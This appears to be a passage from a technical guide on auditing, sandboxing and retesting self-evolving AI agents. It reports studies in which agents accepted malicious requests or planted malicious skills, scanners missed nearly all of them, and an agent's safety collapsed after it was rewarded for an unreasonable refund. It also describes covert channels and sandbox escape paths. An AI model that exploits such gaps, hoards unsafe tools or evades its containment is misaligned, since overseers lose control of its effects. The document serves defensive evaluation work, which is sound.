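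In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run an unknown program, varying only which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills and in 17 of 18 with no skills at all. The pair made the action possible but did not make the models more likely to comply. An agent that can write its own scripts, like the pipeline agent, can already do most of what a pair of saved tools would allow. Combinations matter more when a tool has special access, such as a stored password, or when one tool sends data directly to another without passing it through the model.

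The number of pairs among n tools is n(n − 1)/2. For the pipeline agent, that is

40 × 39 / 2 = 780

The agent's 40 tools form 780 pairs, and testing them all at ten minutes a pair would take 130 hours. Adding one more tool would bring the total to 820 pairs. Testing the 9,880 groups of three that the 40 tools form would take over 1,600 hours at the same rate. If the marketplace's 4% applied here, about 31 of the 780 pairs would be risky, but tools built for one company's data may combine quite differently from a marketplace's skills.

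Auditors therefore have to sample, and they should start with the pairs that could do the most damage. Suppose six of the 40 tools read confidential supplier data and five others can send something outside the company. Then 6 × 5 = 30 pairs could leak data, and the auditor can test them all in five hours. Auditors could make a similar list of pairs in which one tool reads files from strangers and the other writes to the central database. They can also use the agent's logs to see which tools run in the same task.

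The auditor should also test some of the remaining 750 pairs at random, in case the list of dangers was incomplete. A random sample of 60 would detect a common problem but could easily miss a rare one. If none of the 60 shows a fault, as many as 35 of the 750 could still be faulty (at 95% confidence).

### Checks on saving and on reuse

Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool for vulnerabilities before the agent saves it, then having a language model check it again before the agent reuses it in a new setting. Both checks are necessary because about half of the unsafe outcomes in their results involved a tool that was itself sound. They did not test the proposal, but Mao and colleagues tested something similar for skills.

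Their system, SafeEvolve, has a language model read each new skill and its history and mark any unsafe steps. A second component can delete or narrow those steps but can't add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills that repeatedly appear in harmful runs. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table compares both versions with other safeguards on OpenClaw.

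| Safeguard | Harm on later harmless tasks | Those tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but its agents completed fewer tasks than agents with no safeguard. SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. Each row covers 150 attempts, so 4.0% and 5.3% are six and eight harmful outcomes. That difference is too small to show which of the three strictest safeguards is safest, but all three were much safer than no safeguard. Surprisingly, just keeping the skills that helped (the last row) removed more than half of the harm.

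Checks protect an agent only if every new skill has to pass them. In a case study, Lin and colleagues tried to plant 40 malicious skills in Hermes, which writes skills for itself after reviewing its conversations. Hermes saved all 40 because, by default, it scans the skills that users install but not the ones it writes. Even on the scanned route, the scanner blocked only one of the 40. (The paper's conclusion gives a different result for the scanner, five out of eight.) OpenClaw held all 40 in a queue for the user's approval. The experiment ended there, so it shows that the queue works but did not test whether a busy user would reject the skills in it.

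Prompts take fewer resources than either kind of check, but they are less dependable. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with misleading histories, the same approach cut unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder in the workflow reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

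In the 2026 replication, the effect of a warning depended heavily on the model. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3%, but Kimi K2's acceptance fell only from 88% to 87%. On unsafe tool reuse, the warning made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kimi K2 did slightly worse with it.

### Auditing the tools that do the checking

A company could also let agents build the safety checks. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, from November 2026, presents EVOLVE, a system that writes "guardrail tools", small programs that check whether another agent's planned actions are safe. When EVOLVE encounters a new kind of risk, it writes a tool for it and merges the tool with any similar one in its library. It then runs the result in a sandbox, and a separate auditing agent looks for ten common types of vulnerability. Tools that fail go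 back for repair.

Even tools built solely for safety needed auditing. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o as the underlying models, over 20% of new guardrail tools had vulnerabilities on average. The audit reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's tools on programming tasks, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's tools on finance tasks.

These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the auditor and the judge that scored its work were both language models looking for ten types of vulnerability and could easily miss the same problems. A tool can also be free of these vulnerabilities and still fail to recognize a dangerous action. EVOLVE as a whole was good at recognizing dangerous actions and beat four other systems on three benchmarks, but the researchers did not test how much of that accuracy depended on the audit. If the pipeline agent's owner adopted such a library, a person should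 still test some of the guardrails against known bad actions.

### Repeating the tests

An agent's behaviour can change gradually or all at once, and a single audit can't show which to expect. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly collapsed, so an audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before the collapse and received a high rating for it.

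By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that their agents' safety fell early and never returned to its starting level. In longer runs of over 800 steps, it continued to decline.

Accumulated memory can also make an agent safer. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent that learns from verified successes and failures in handling hazards. Every 20 episodes, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on the same 90 tasks. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 17.8% with no memory to 42.2% after 60 episodes. This system tested what it learned about hazards before saving it, whereas the harmful memories in the other studies mostly recorded how to finish a job or please a user.

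Keeping old copies of the agent's state makes a sudden change much easier to trace. Suppose the company copies the pipeline agent's state every ten tasks, giving 20 copies by task 200, and the latest one fails a test that the fresh agent passed. The auditor can test the copy from task 100, then the one from task 50 or 150 depending on the result, and continue halving the interval. After four or five tests, the auditor will know which ten tasks the behaviour changed during. This works if the fault persisted once it appeared and the test gives consistent results.

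### What an outside auditor needs to see

An outside auditor who can only send requests to the running agent can't carry out most of these steps. The table lists what the company would have to provide.

| Access | What the auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|
| A complete copy of the agent's state, made by the harness or a separate service | Tools or notes that the company, or the agent, left out |
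| A fresh installation with the same model version and settings | Whether a fault comes from the accumulated state or was there from the start |
| Permission to run both copies repeatedly in isolation, with parts removed | Which tool or note causes a fault |
| The harness code and settings that control what the agent saves | Routes that avoid the checks, like the one in Hermes |
| Earlier copies, including deleted tools and rejected proposals | When a fault began, and whether anyone removes dangerous tools |
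| Logs of which tools the agent used, and in which tasks | Which of the 780 pairs matter in practice |

The auditor doesn't need the model's weights for any of this, which helps a company that rents its model from a provider. But the provider has to keep the same version available throughout the audit. If it replaces the model partway through, the auditor can no longer separate the effect of the new model from that of the accumulated state.

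Confidentiality is harder to handle. The pipeline agent's notes contain suppliers' prices, and the company may want to delete them before handing anything over. That would change the agent under test, because the deleted notes might be the ones causing the trouble. It is better for the auditor to work on the company's own machines with the full copy and take away only the results. The auditor should also choose the date of the copy and give little notice. Otherwise, the company could tidy the library beforehand, and the audited agent would differ from the one it normally runs.

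## Setting the limits of a sandbox when agents build inside it

An evaluator ranking two models for the pipeline agent's job can score the finished loads and ignore the package store. But if the test agents can publish to the live store, the finance agent may install a tool that one of them wrote during the test, and the company's reports will depend on experimental code. The evaluator therefore also needs a containment boundary, which the agent's effects must not cross. It has to enclose everything the agent can change and everything that acts on those changes, so it is usually wider than the boundary used for scoring.

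### Following what the agent writes

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but this is impractical because even opening a file requires a call to the operating system. Lampson instead proposed making confinement transitive, so that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

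The same reasoning applies to harmful changes as well as leaks. Agents often affect each other without any direct call, because one leaves a file and another picks it up later, so the rule has to follow what each party can write:

1. Start with the agent.
2. List everything it can write to, including notes, packages, messages, database rows and scheduled jobs.
3. Add every program, agent or person that reads any of these and acts on it.
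4. List what the new members can write to, and return to step 3. Stop when a round adds nobody.

In symbols,

B₀ = {the agent}

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ plus everyone who reads and acts on something that a member of Bₖ can write to

This search has the same form as the one for the descendants of `make_reader`, but it uses permissions rather than records of what has already happened, so an evaluator can do it before the agent has built anything.

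Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do itself, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. A list of direct permissions is too short because it leaves out those indirect effects. The pipeline agent has no permission to edit a finance report, but it has some authority over every report that uses its date reader.

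In a suitably strict system, a program can gain access to something new only through something it can already reach. If the sandbox works this way, the agent can write a hundred more tools without widening the boundary. Ordinary operating systems are looser. A script usually runs with all the rights of the account that started it, so in step 2 the evaluator has to list everything the agent's account can write to, regardless of what each tool is for.

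The search also assumes that anything the agent reads can influence anything it writes. This is cautious, but the alternatives are poor. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) points out that without a model of which parts of a prompt affect the output, an analysis has to assume that all of them do or that none do. Older tracking methods follow a value from one memory location to the next. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), they don't transfer directly because a language model may paraphrase the text it reads or choose a tool based on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys newer defences, including Fides, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces the labels while the agent runs. Such labels might eventually justify a narrower boundary.

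### The pipeline agent's boundary

Here is the search for the invented pipeline agent, as it runs in production.

| Round | What the newest members can write to | Who reads it and acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's tools, notes and scheduled jobs; instructions to subagents; the package store; the central database | Its own later runs, the job scheduler, its subagents, the finance agent, every other agent that installs packages, and programs that query the database |
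| 2 | Finance reports, and whatever the other agents' jobs let them change | Managers, warehouse staff and customers |
| 3 | Orders and payments | Suppliers and banks |
| 4 | Supplier files, and the suppliers' dealings with everyone else | The pipeline agent, already inside, and a large part of the economy |

The package store widens the boundary the most. Suppose 12 other agents install packages from it, and five of them can send email outside the company. The pipeline agent may have no email access, but any of those five could install its code. According to OpenAI (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, something similar happened in July 2026, when test runs that OpenAI treated as isolated became connected through a shared package service and affected outside companies.

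Applied literally, the search would continue beyond the company, so the evaluator has to decide where a path ends. Lampson's rule allows for this by exempting programs that the customer trusts. Miller and Shapiro are more exact: permissions alone can establish only "no" or "maybe", but you can get a tighter answer by also considering how particular components behave. A component can end a path if it reliably blocks the harmful effect and the agent can't change it. A manager who checks each payment against an invoice may qualify, but one who approves 300 payments with a single click doesn't. As with an authorization boundary, each end point should have a named owner.

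For a test, it is easier to cut the paths early. The evaluator gives the pipeline agent test copies of the package store, the database and the finance agent, and disconnects them all from the live systems. The first round then adds only the agent's later runs, the scheduler, the subagents and the test finance agent. The second round adds the scoring program and the people who read the results.

An evaluator who opens the agent's folder on a laptop and builds the project may unintentionally run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the computer they run on, warns that a shared project folder can contain files that run during normal development, such as build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). The results should therefore leave the sandbox as plain data, or stay inside it until someone has reviewed them.

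### What Inspect keeps outside the sandbox

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. With Inspect, most of an agent's software runs outside the sandbox, even though people often say that the agent runs "in" it.

| Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| The model | Shell commands and Python code that the model asks to run |
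| Inspect itself, which calls the model | Files that the evaluator copies in for the task |
| The code of tools, agents and scorers | Scripts and other files that the agent creates |
| Tools that don't use the sandbox, such as web search | Extra machines for the task, such as a server to attack |

AISI's *Custom Tools* explains that Inspect carries out the model's tool calls by running functions. If the model asks to run a script, the function runs outside the sandbox and sends only the command into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason for this layout, since Inspect starts everything that happens inside. The layout also requires everyone to trust the code outside, much as Lampson's customer has to trust the operating system.

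Whether a self-built tool runs inside the sandbox depends on how it is called. If a pipeline agent saves its date reader as a script and runs it from the command line, the code stays inside the sandbox. If the harness instead loads the script as one of its own tool functions, the same code runs outside, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. A harness that adopts tools written by an agent should run them inside the sandbox.

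Inspect gives each task attempt its own sandbox, and its automatically generated configuration blocks network access. But AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a custom configuration replaces the generated one, including the network block, and Docker's own default allows outgoing internet access. An evaluator who writes a custom configuration only to add memory could accidentally connect the sandbox to the internet.

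By default, Inspect also does not give a sandbox write access to folders on the host computer, because an agent could then change the configuration of later evaluations. The search would find this path in its first round: the agent writes to the folder, Inspect reads it, and Inspect sets up the next sandbox.

Model providers offer web search and code execution tools that run on their own servers, where the evaluator's sandbox cannot control them. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises that turning on such a tool should count as granting network access.

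### What each restriction costs

The simplest way to stop one run from affecting another is to start each in a fresh environment. Lampson set a similar requirement, that a confined program must not keep information from one call to the next. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) gives the example of a document-reading tool that keeps a salary sheet from one job and sends it out with an invoice from a later one. Starting a new process for each call removes the stored sheet. But an evaluator who wipes everything can't observe what the agent accumulates, so the test in the pipeline agent's boundary statement resets the environment only between histories.

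Stronger isolation can also lower scores. METR's strict level gives some sandboxes a fixed amount of memory, doesn't run 32-bit programs on some of its systems, and can prevent a browser from starting its own protections. A task that needs a graphics processor has to give up part of the isolation. One of METR's settings records every program before letting it start. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 a second with this setting and about 410 without it, although the difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once. An agent that runs many small scripts could run out of time for this reason alone. Running some easy tasks at both levels would show whether the sandbox rather than the model is causing the failures.

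Separate stores keep one agent's mistakes from reaching another, but each agent then has to build its own date reader. Docker offers a compromise for skills, a shared store that some sandboxes can change and others can only read. A sandbox with read-only access can't spread a bad skill, but it can still load one that another sandbox wrote, so Docker treats all the participants as sharing one trust boundary. (Its documentation gives the default as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so the setting is worth checking.) For the pipeline agent, the company could let agents install from a reviewed store and publish only to a private one, with a person moving tools from the private store to the reviewed one.

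Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two Unix commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two file names, so it has to run with permission to open any file its user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. The result is the same, but `cat` needs access only to those two files.

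Red Hat (2026), a software company, applies the principle to an agent with credentials for three systems, which hold performance metrics, logs and internal documents. A malicious instruction planted in the logs could lead the agent to search the documents. Putting more sandboxes around the agent wouldn't help, because it needs all three systems in the same session. Red Hat recommends splitting the agent into three, each with its own sandbox and access to one system.

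The split limits what each agent can do directly, but some agent still has to combine the three reports, and any agent that reads a report may act on text that came from the logs. Splitting works best when the reports have a narrow format. The pipeline agent could use one subagent to fetch supplier files and another, without internet access, to load them, and let only checked rows of data pass between the two. Files that don't fit the format would then take extra work.

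Docker also keeps passwords out of the sandbox by having a program outside add them to each request. The agent can't copy the passwords, but it can still send any request the outside program allows. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it has less permission but much the same authority.

Subagents need at least the same limits as their parent. If the pipeline agent has no internet access but can start a subagent that does, the parent effectively has access too. The harness should start each subagent in the parent's sandbox or in a stricter one. The same rule should apply to scheduled jobs and background services, because they can keep running after the run ends. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, since a person has to approve any access beyond the parent's.

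Reviewing tools before the agent keeps them takes people's time. Suppose each of the 40 tools went through three versions and a review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all takes

40 × 3 × 0.5 = 60 hours

over the 200 tasks, or 18 minutes per task. The company could review only the tools that leave the agent's own library, which would protect the other agents at a much lower cost but leave the central database exposed to the rest. An automatic scan is cheaper still, but one that lets through 39 of 40 malicious skills, as the scanner in Hermes did, can't count as the end of a path. For high-risk runs, METR recommends combining isolation with a person who approves the agent's actions as they happen, because isolation limits where an agent can go and not what it does there.

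### The 1,000-agent Fermat run

Martin (2026) describes a much larger system with a clear layout in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of code (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In November, Anthropic reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours.

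A lead agent and 999 helpers had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They started with 47 results from the September proof, so the two times aren't a fair comparison of methods.

Each agent had its own sandbox on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. Each sandbox connected only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database.

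| Part | Private or shared | What could pass through it to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Files, command line, Lean and its mathematics library | Private, one set per agent | Nothing directly |
| Git branch (a separate line of work in the repository) | One per agent | Proofs, once the agent asks to merge them |
| Main branch of the repository | Shared | Proofs that any agent can build on |
| Database | Shared | Instructions, claims on tasks, notes and records of finished work |
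| Gateway | Shared, outside every sandbox | All requests to the repository and database, and their results |

If the search starts from one helper, the first round adds the other 999 agents and the grader that checks submitted proofs, because the helper can write to the database and submit work to the repository. The other agents write to the same two places, so the second round adds little except the staff who read the results. For containment, the 1,000 sandboxes therefore form one system, whose outer edge includes the gateway, the database and the repository. For scoring, the run is one observation, as it would be for any team whose members share their findings.

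Separate sandboxes were still worthwhile. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. With separate machines, an agent that fills its disk stops only itself. The gateway also gives staff one place to limit and record what passes between agents, although a fault there could affect all the agents at once.

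One of the two shared stores is easier to check than the other. The grader could test whether a submitted proof was valid, which is an unusually strong check. But a proof checker can't judge a database note that says an approach is hopeless, and such a note could mislead 999 readers. Anthropic added other safeguards, including a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran.

Mathematics also suits this design because the agents could do everything offline, with Lean and its library already installed. The pipeline agent, however, has to fetch files from suppliers. An evaluator could imitate the Fermat layout by recording a month of supplier files and serving them from inside the boundary, but would then learn little about how the agent handles problems with a supplier's website.

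### Channels that remain

Even a complete list of files, messages and databases omits what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, one program can send a signal by varying the load it puts on a computer, and another can read it from changes in the computer's performance. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find all such channels in even a moderately complex system, and suggested limiting how much information they can carry if removing them would take too many resources.

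Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks isn't enough to limit harm when the sender and receiver can both reason about what would do the most damage. A one-bit channel can't reveal a supplier's price list, but it can carry the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company is about to drop that supplier. A limit on leaked information therefore limits harm only if the sender isn't strategic, the two sides have no shared understanding of which fact to send, or the channel is too small for even the most damaging fact.

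The argument is theoretical, and Schroeder de Witt doesn't measure how often agents communicate this way. It has little bearing on a faulty date reader, because the fault isn't an attempt to communicate. It matters more in a test of a very capable model that handles real secrets. In that case, the evaluator can reduce the possible harm directly by replacing the supplier prices with invented ones before the test begins.

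## Deciding when a change calls for a new evaluation

The boundary statement describes the pipeline agent on the night after task 200, and the agent goes back to work the next morning. By then it has saved 40 tools. If each went through three versions, it has changed its library 120 times. The evaluation in the statement runs 30 histories of 50 tasks, or 1,500 test tasks, so repeating it after every change would have taken

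120 × 1,500 = 180,000 test tasks

to cover 200 tasks of real work. Time is also short. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which sets out safety practices for developers of the most capable models, suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An agent that saved a tool every working day would have 20 new ones before the results came in. The company therefore has to decide which changes can wait.

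### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest rule is to retest on a schedule. Nobody has to judge whether a change matters, and the agent can't delay a test by making its changes look small. It is better to count tasks or saved changes than days, because the agent might save 30 tools one month and none the next. A schedule still misses whatever happens between tests, including a sudden collapse like the one at round 60 of the customer service simulation.

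A rule based on the size of a change, such as the number of new tools or edited lines, can trigger a new evaluation immediately, but size is a poor guide to effect. Changing "reject" to "skip" in the date reader's instructions is a dangerous one-word edit, while reformatting all 40 tools would edit thousands of lines and probably affect nothing. If the rule is applied to each change separately, it also misses a gradual build-up of tools added one at a time. It doesn't detect changes outside the agent, such as a supplier's new file format or a new method of attack.

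The company can also measure performance directly by regularly running a copy of the agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks, which the agent never encounters in its work. If the score changes too much, the company orders a full retest. This detects any large enough change in how well the agent does those tasks, whatever the cause, but misses everything the tasks don't measure. For example, a tool that loads files correctly but also sends a copy to an outsider would not change the score. The score also changes only after the fault is already in the agent, and someone still has to decide how often to check.

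### The cost of checking less often

Suppose the company runs the held-out tasks after every 50 tasks of real work. A sudden fault is equally likely to appear anywhere in that interval, so it goes unnoticed for 25 tasks on average, and for up to 50. This assumes that the check always catches the fault. If each check has an independent probability p of catching it, the average delay with checks every k tasks is

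k × (1/p − 1/2)

With k = 50 and p = 0.5, the delay is 75 tasks.

More frequent checks shorten the delay but cost more. Let C be the cost of a check, λ the chance that a serious fault appears in any one task, and h the harm per task while nobody notices. If faults are rare and the checks are reliable, the average cost per task is

C/k + λ·h·k/2

and it is lowest when

k = √(2C / (λ·h))

For example, if a check costs $500, a fault appears once in 500 tasks and an unnoticed fault does $200 of damage per task, the best interval is

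√(2 × 500 / (0.002 × 200)) = 50 tasks

The checks and the damage then cost a total of $20 per task, compared with $52 when checking every 10 tasks and $42.50 when checking every 200. These figures are invented, and λ would be hard to estimate in practice, but a rough estimate is enough because the total changes little near the best interval.

The formula doesn't help with harm that the company can't undo. If a faulty tool could publish every supplier's prices in one night, a delay of one task is too long, and the company has to prevent the leak by limiting what the tool can access.

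### How other fields handle approved products that change

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, used to make providers request permission for significant changes. It follows NIST in defining these as changes likely to ["substantively affect"](#) a system's security or privacy.

 According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), providers have been able to notify the government instead since February 2026. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), divide these changes into three classes:

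- Routine recurring changes are regular maintenance, such as patches and ordinary bug fixes. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone.
- Adaptive changes need some planning but usually add no significant new risk. The provider notifies its government customers within 10 business days of finishing.
- Transformative changes alter the service's risks or require extensive new security work. The provider gives notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 business days before, then reports after finishing and after checking the result.

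The provider chooses the class and has to keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. A notification has to include the reason for the change, an analysis of its impact, and the name and title of whoever approved it.

A bug fix to the date reader would probably be routine. But the classes fit agents awkwardly. "Routine" partly means frequent, so the more often an agent changes itself, the easier it is to call its changes routine. FedRAMP exempts routine changes on the grounds that mature processes find and fix their risks, so the company should use the exemption only for tools that go through such a process. For transformative changes, the 30-day notice period is too slow for agents. At one task per working day, the pipeline agent would save about 18 tool versions in that time.

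The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes authorized in advance. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a manufacturer submits when it applies to sell a device. Each plan contains the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The manufacturer has to follow the method in the plan, and changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

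A plan for the pipeline agent might allow new readers for supplier files if each passes the data team's tests on files the agent hasn't seen. The impact assessment might list the worst likely result as a set of wrong rows, which the company can replace from a backup. This plan would cover the date reader but not a tool that emails suppliers.

A Common Criteria security certificate covers an exact version of a product, and the procedure for handling later changes is called assurance continuity. Under *Assurance Continuity* (2021), published by CCDB, the board that maintains the requirements, the developer writes an impact analysis report identifying all the evidence that a change affects. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the change is minor or major. For a minor change, it extends the certificate to the new version, generally for up to two years after certification.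 For a major change, an independent laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing any results that still apply. Sweden's scheme now uses version 3.1 of the requirements, from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

These rules deal well with two weaknesses of size-based triggers. Whether a change is major depends on its effect on the evidence for security, since an edit to a tiny part of a product can undermine the case for the whole. A set of minor changes also counts as major if the combined effect is major, so Japan's certification body, IPA, tells developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the latest change. Laboratories can also retest products that haven't changed, to see whether they still resist attack after attackers have learned new techniques.

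However, the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. According to CCDB, a change to software outside the Target of Evaluation is likely to be minor if the interface stays the same. A company that certified the pipeline agent without its tool library could therefore let the library grow for a long time without triggering a re-evaluation.

Nobody wrote these schemes for self-built tools, so the table applies them by analogy.

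| Change | FedRAMP | FDA plan | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date_reader` learns a new date format | Routine: no notice | Covered, if it passes the planned tests | Probably minor, once the authority agrees |
| The agent rewrites `make_reader`, which drafts other tools | Probably adaptive: notice afterwards | Covered only if the plan includes tools that make tools | A change to the development environment: a laboratory rechecks the affected parts if the change is otherwise minor |
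| A new tool sends supplier files to an outside translation service | Transformative: notice beforehand | Outside the plan: probably a new application | Major, if the certified claims say that files stay inside the company |

The FDA's approach suits frequent changes best, because people make the difficult decision before the agent starts saving tools. Common Criteria is a better model for the full retest, where an outsider should judge whether the old evidence still holds.

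### What AI rules say about changes after release

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from the systems people build with them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code of Practice covers these models but not "mere AI systems". The Code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The pipeline agent is a system, so the chapter places no duties on the company that runs it, although the chapter may apply to the developer of the agent's model.

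Even so, the European Commission's Code requires that developer to look beyond the model itself. Its definition of a model includes versions "with access to different tools". Elicitation has to match both what relevant attackers could achieve and how people are likely to use the model, for example by using equivalent scaffolding or tools. This is close to testing both the strongest agent someone could build and the deployed product.

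The Code also covers changes after release. Each developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. Examples include "access to additional tools", more computing power during use, and material changes in how systems integrate the model. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed.

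It is less clear whether tools an agent builds for itself count as additional tools. The wording doesn't specify who has to provide them. A single tool for reading dates would hardly be a material change, but a product in which thousands of agents saved and shared tools for months might be. Because the developer didn't make those tools, it might not have to assess the change before release, only to update the report within a reasonable time of learning about the problem. The developer has to monitor its model in its own products, but it may know little about what agents build in other companies' products.

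*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts. The provisions on modified models don't mention tools or harnesses, and the specific modifications the law names elsewhere, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change the model's weights. A developer could therefore argue that giving an old model a harness that saves tools doesn't require a new report.

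SB 53 also has a time-based trigger for models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer has to send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The summary could include agents that have been building tools inside the company, but only if the assessment covers them.

Both sets of rules leave important decisions to the developers' own safety frameworks. The Code requires each framework to describe and justify the points at which the developer will run lighter tests between full assessments. It suggests defining these points by time, computing power, user access or "affordances", which include access to tools, but offers these only as examples. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but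 signing doesn't commit them to a trigger based on changes to tools or the harness.

A company that relies on one of these frameworks should therefore check whether the framework names such a trigger and who decides when a change is large enough to require a new evaluation. The answer affects products like OpenAI's dots, which inherited their model's dangerous-capability ratings.

### A retest policy for the pipeline agent

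The following hypothetical policy requires logging routine changes, having a person review new access, and running a full evaluation only when there are signs that the old result no longer holds.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent saves or revises a tool or note within its existing permissions | The harness logs the change and creates a provenance record |
| The agent asks for a new permission, password or network connection, or wants to publish a tool to the shared package store | A data engineer reviews the request before it takes effect |
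| Another agent or program starts using something the pipeline agent writes | The platform team reviews the new connection |
| The agent completes another 50 tasks | A frozen copy attempts 100 held-out jobs five times each, and 100 risky requests once each |
| The held-out score is more than six points above or below the last full evaluation | Full retest |
| The agent accepts at least six more risky requests than at the last full evaluation | Full retest |
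| The company changes the model or the harness | Full retest before the change goes live |
| Six months pass without a full retest | Full retest |

The regular checks take 600 test runs for every 50 real tasks, or 12 per task. A full evaluation after every change would have taken 900 per task.

The six-point margin allows for chance. Suppose the agent completed 72% of its 500 attempts at the last full evaluation. The standard error of that score is at most

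√(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.8 points. If nothing has changed, fewer than 4% of checks will exceed the margin. A true fall of six points would trigger a retest only about half the time, while a fall of ten points would do so about nine times in ten. If the company needs to catch smaller changes, it has to pay for more runs.

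A large rise also triggers a retest because, although it may be good news, it could mean that answers to the held-out jobs have leaked into the agent's notes, or that the agent can now do things nobody has tested. The risky requests need their own trigger because an agent can become less safe while completing just as many jobs. If six requests changed and changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all six would go from refused to accepted is 1 in 64.

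The company compares each score with the one from the last full evaluation, not with the previous check. Suppose the agent scored 72% in a full evaluation at task 200, then 70%, 68% and 65% at the next three checks. No single drop is larger than three points, but the total drop is seven, so the company orders a full retest at task 350. In the meantime, it can run the copy from task 200, without the tools the agent has saved since.

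The held-out jobs will become outdated as suppliers change their files. When the company replaces some of the jobs, it can run both the current agent and the last fully evaluated copy on the new set. The older copy provides a new baseline, so an easier or harder set won't look like a change in the agent. After every check, the company wipes the test copy so that nothing it learned reaches the working agent.

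### Can anyone specify an agent's changes in advance?

A predetermined plan works for a medical device because the manufacturer knows roughly what it will change. It may intend to retrain the device's model on new scans, for example. But nobody can list the tools the pipeline agent will write after task 200, because they depend on what suppliers send and what goes wrong. A plan that allowed "useful data tools" would cover almost anything, while one that named each tool would soon be out of date.

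The company can still specify what any future tool may access. It could let the agent write any code that reads only from the supplier folder, writes only to a temporary table and has no network access. A sandbox can enforce those limits on a tool whose code no one has read, provided that the agent can't change the limits or start a subagent with broader access.

This works well for harms that require access, such as leaking prices or deleting another team's records, but much less well for mistakes within the limits. When the date reader can't read a date and silently repeats the one above, it needs no new permission, and the error can pass through the temporary table into the central database. Only a test of the agent's work is likely to reveal such errors, so the company needs the held-out jobs as well as the limits.

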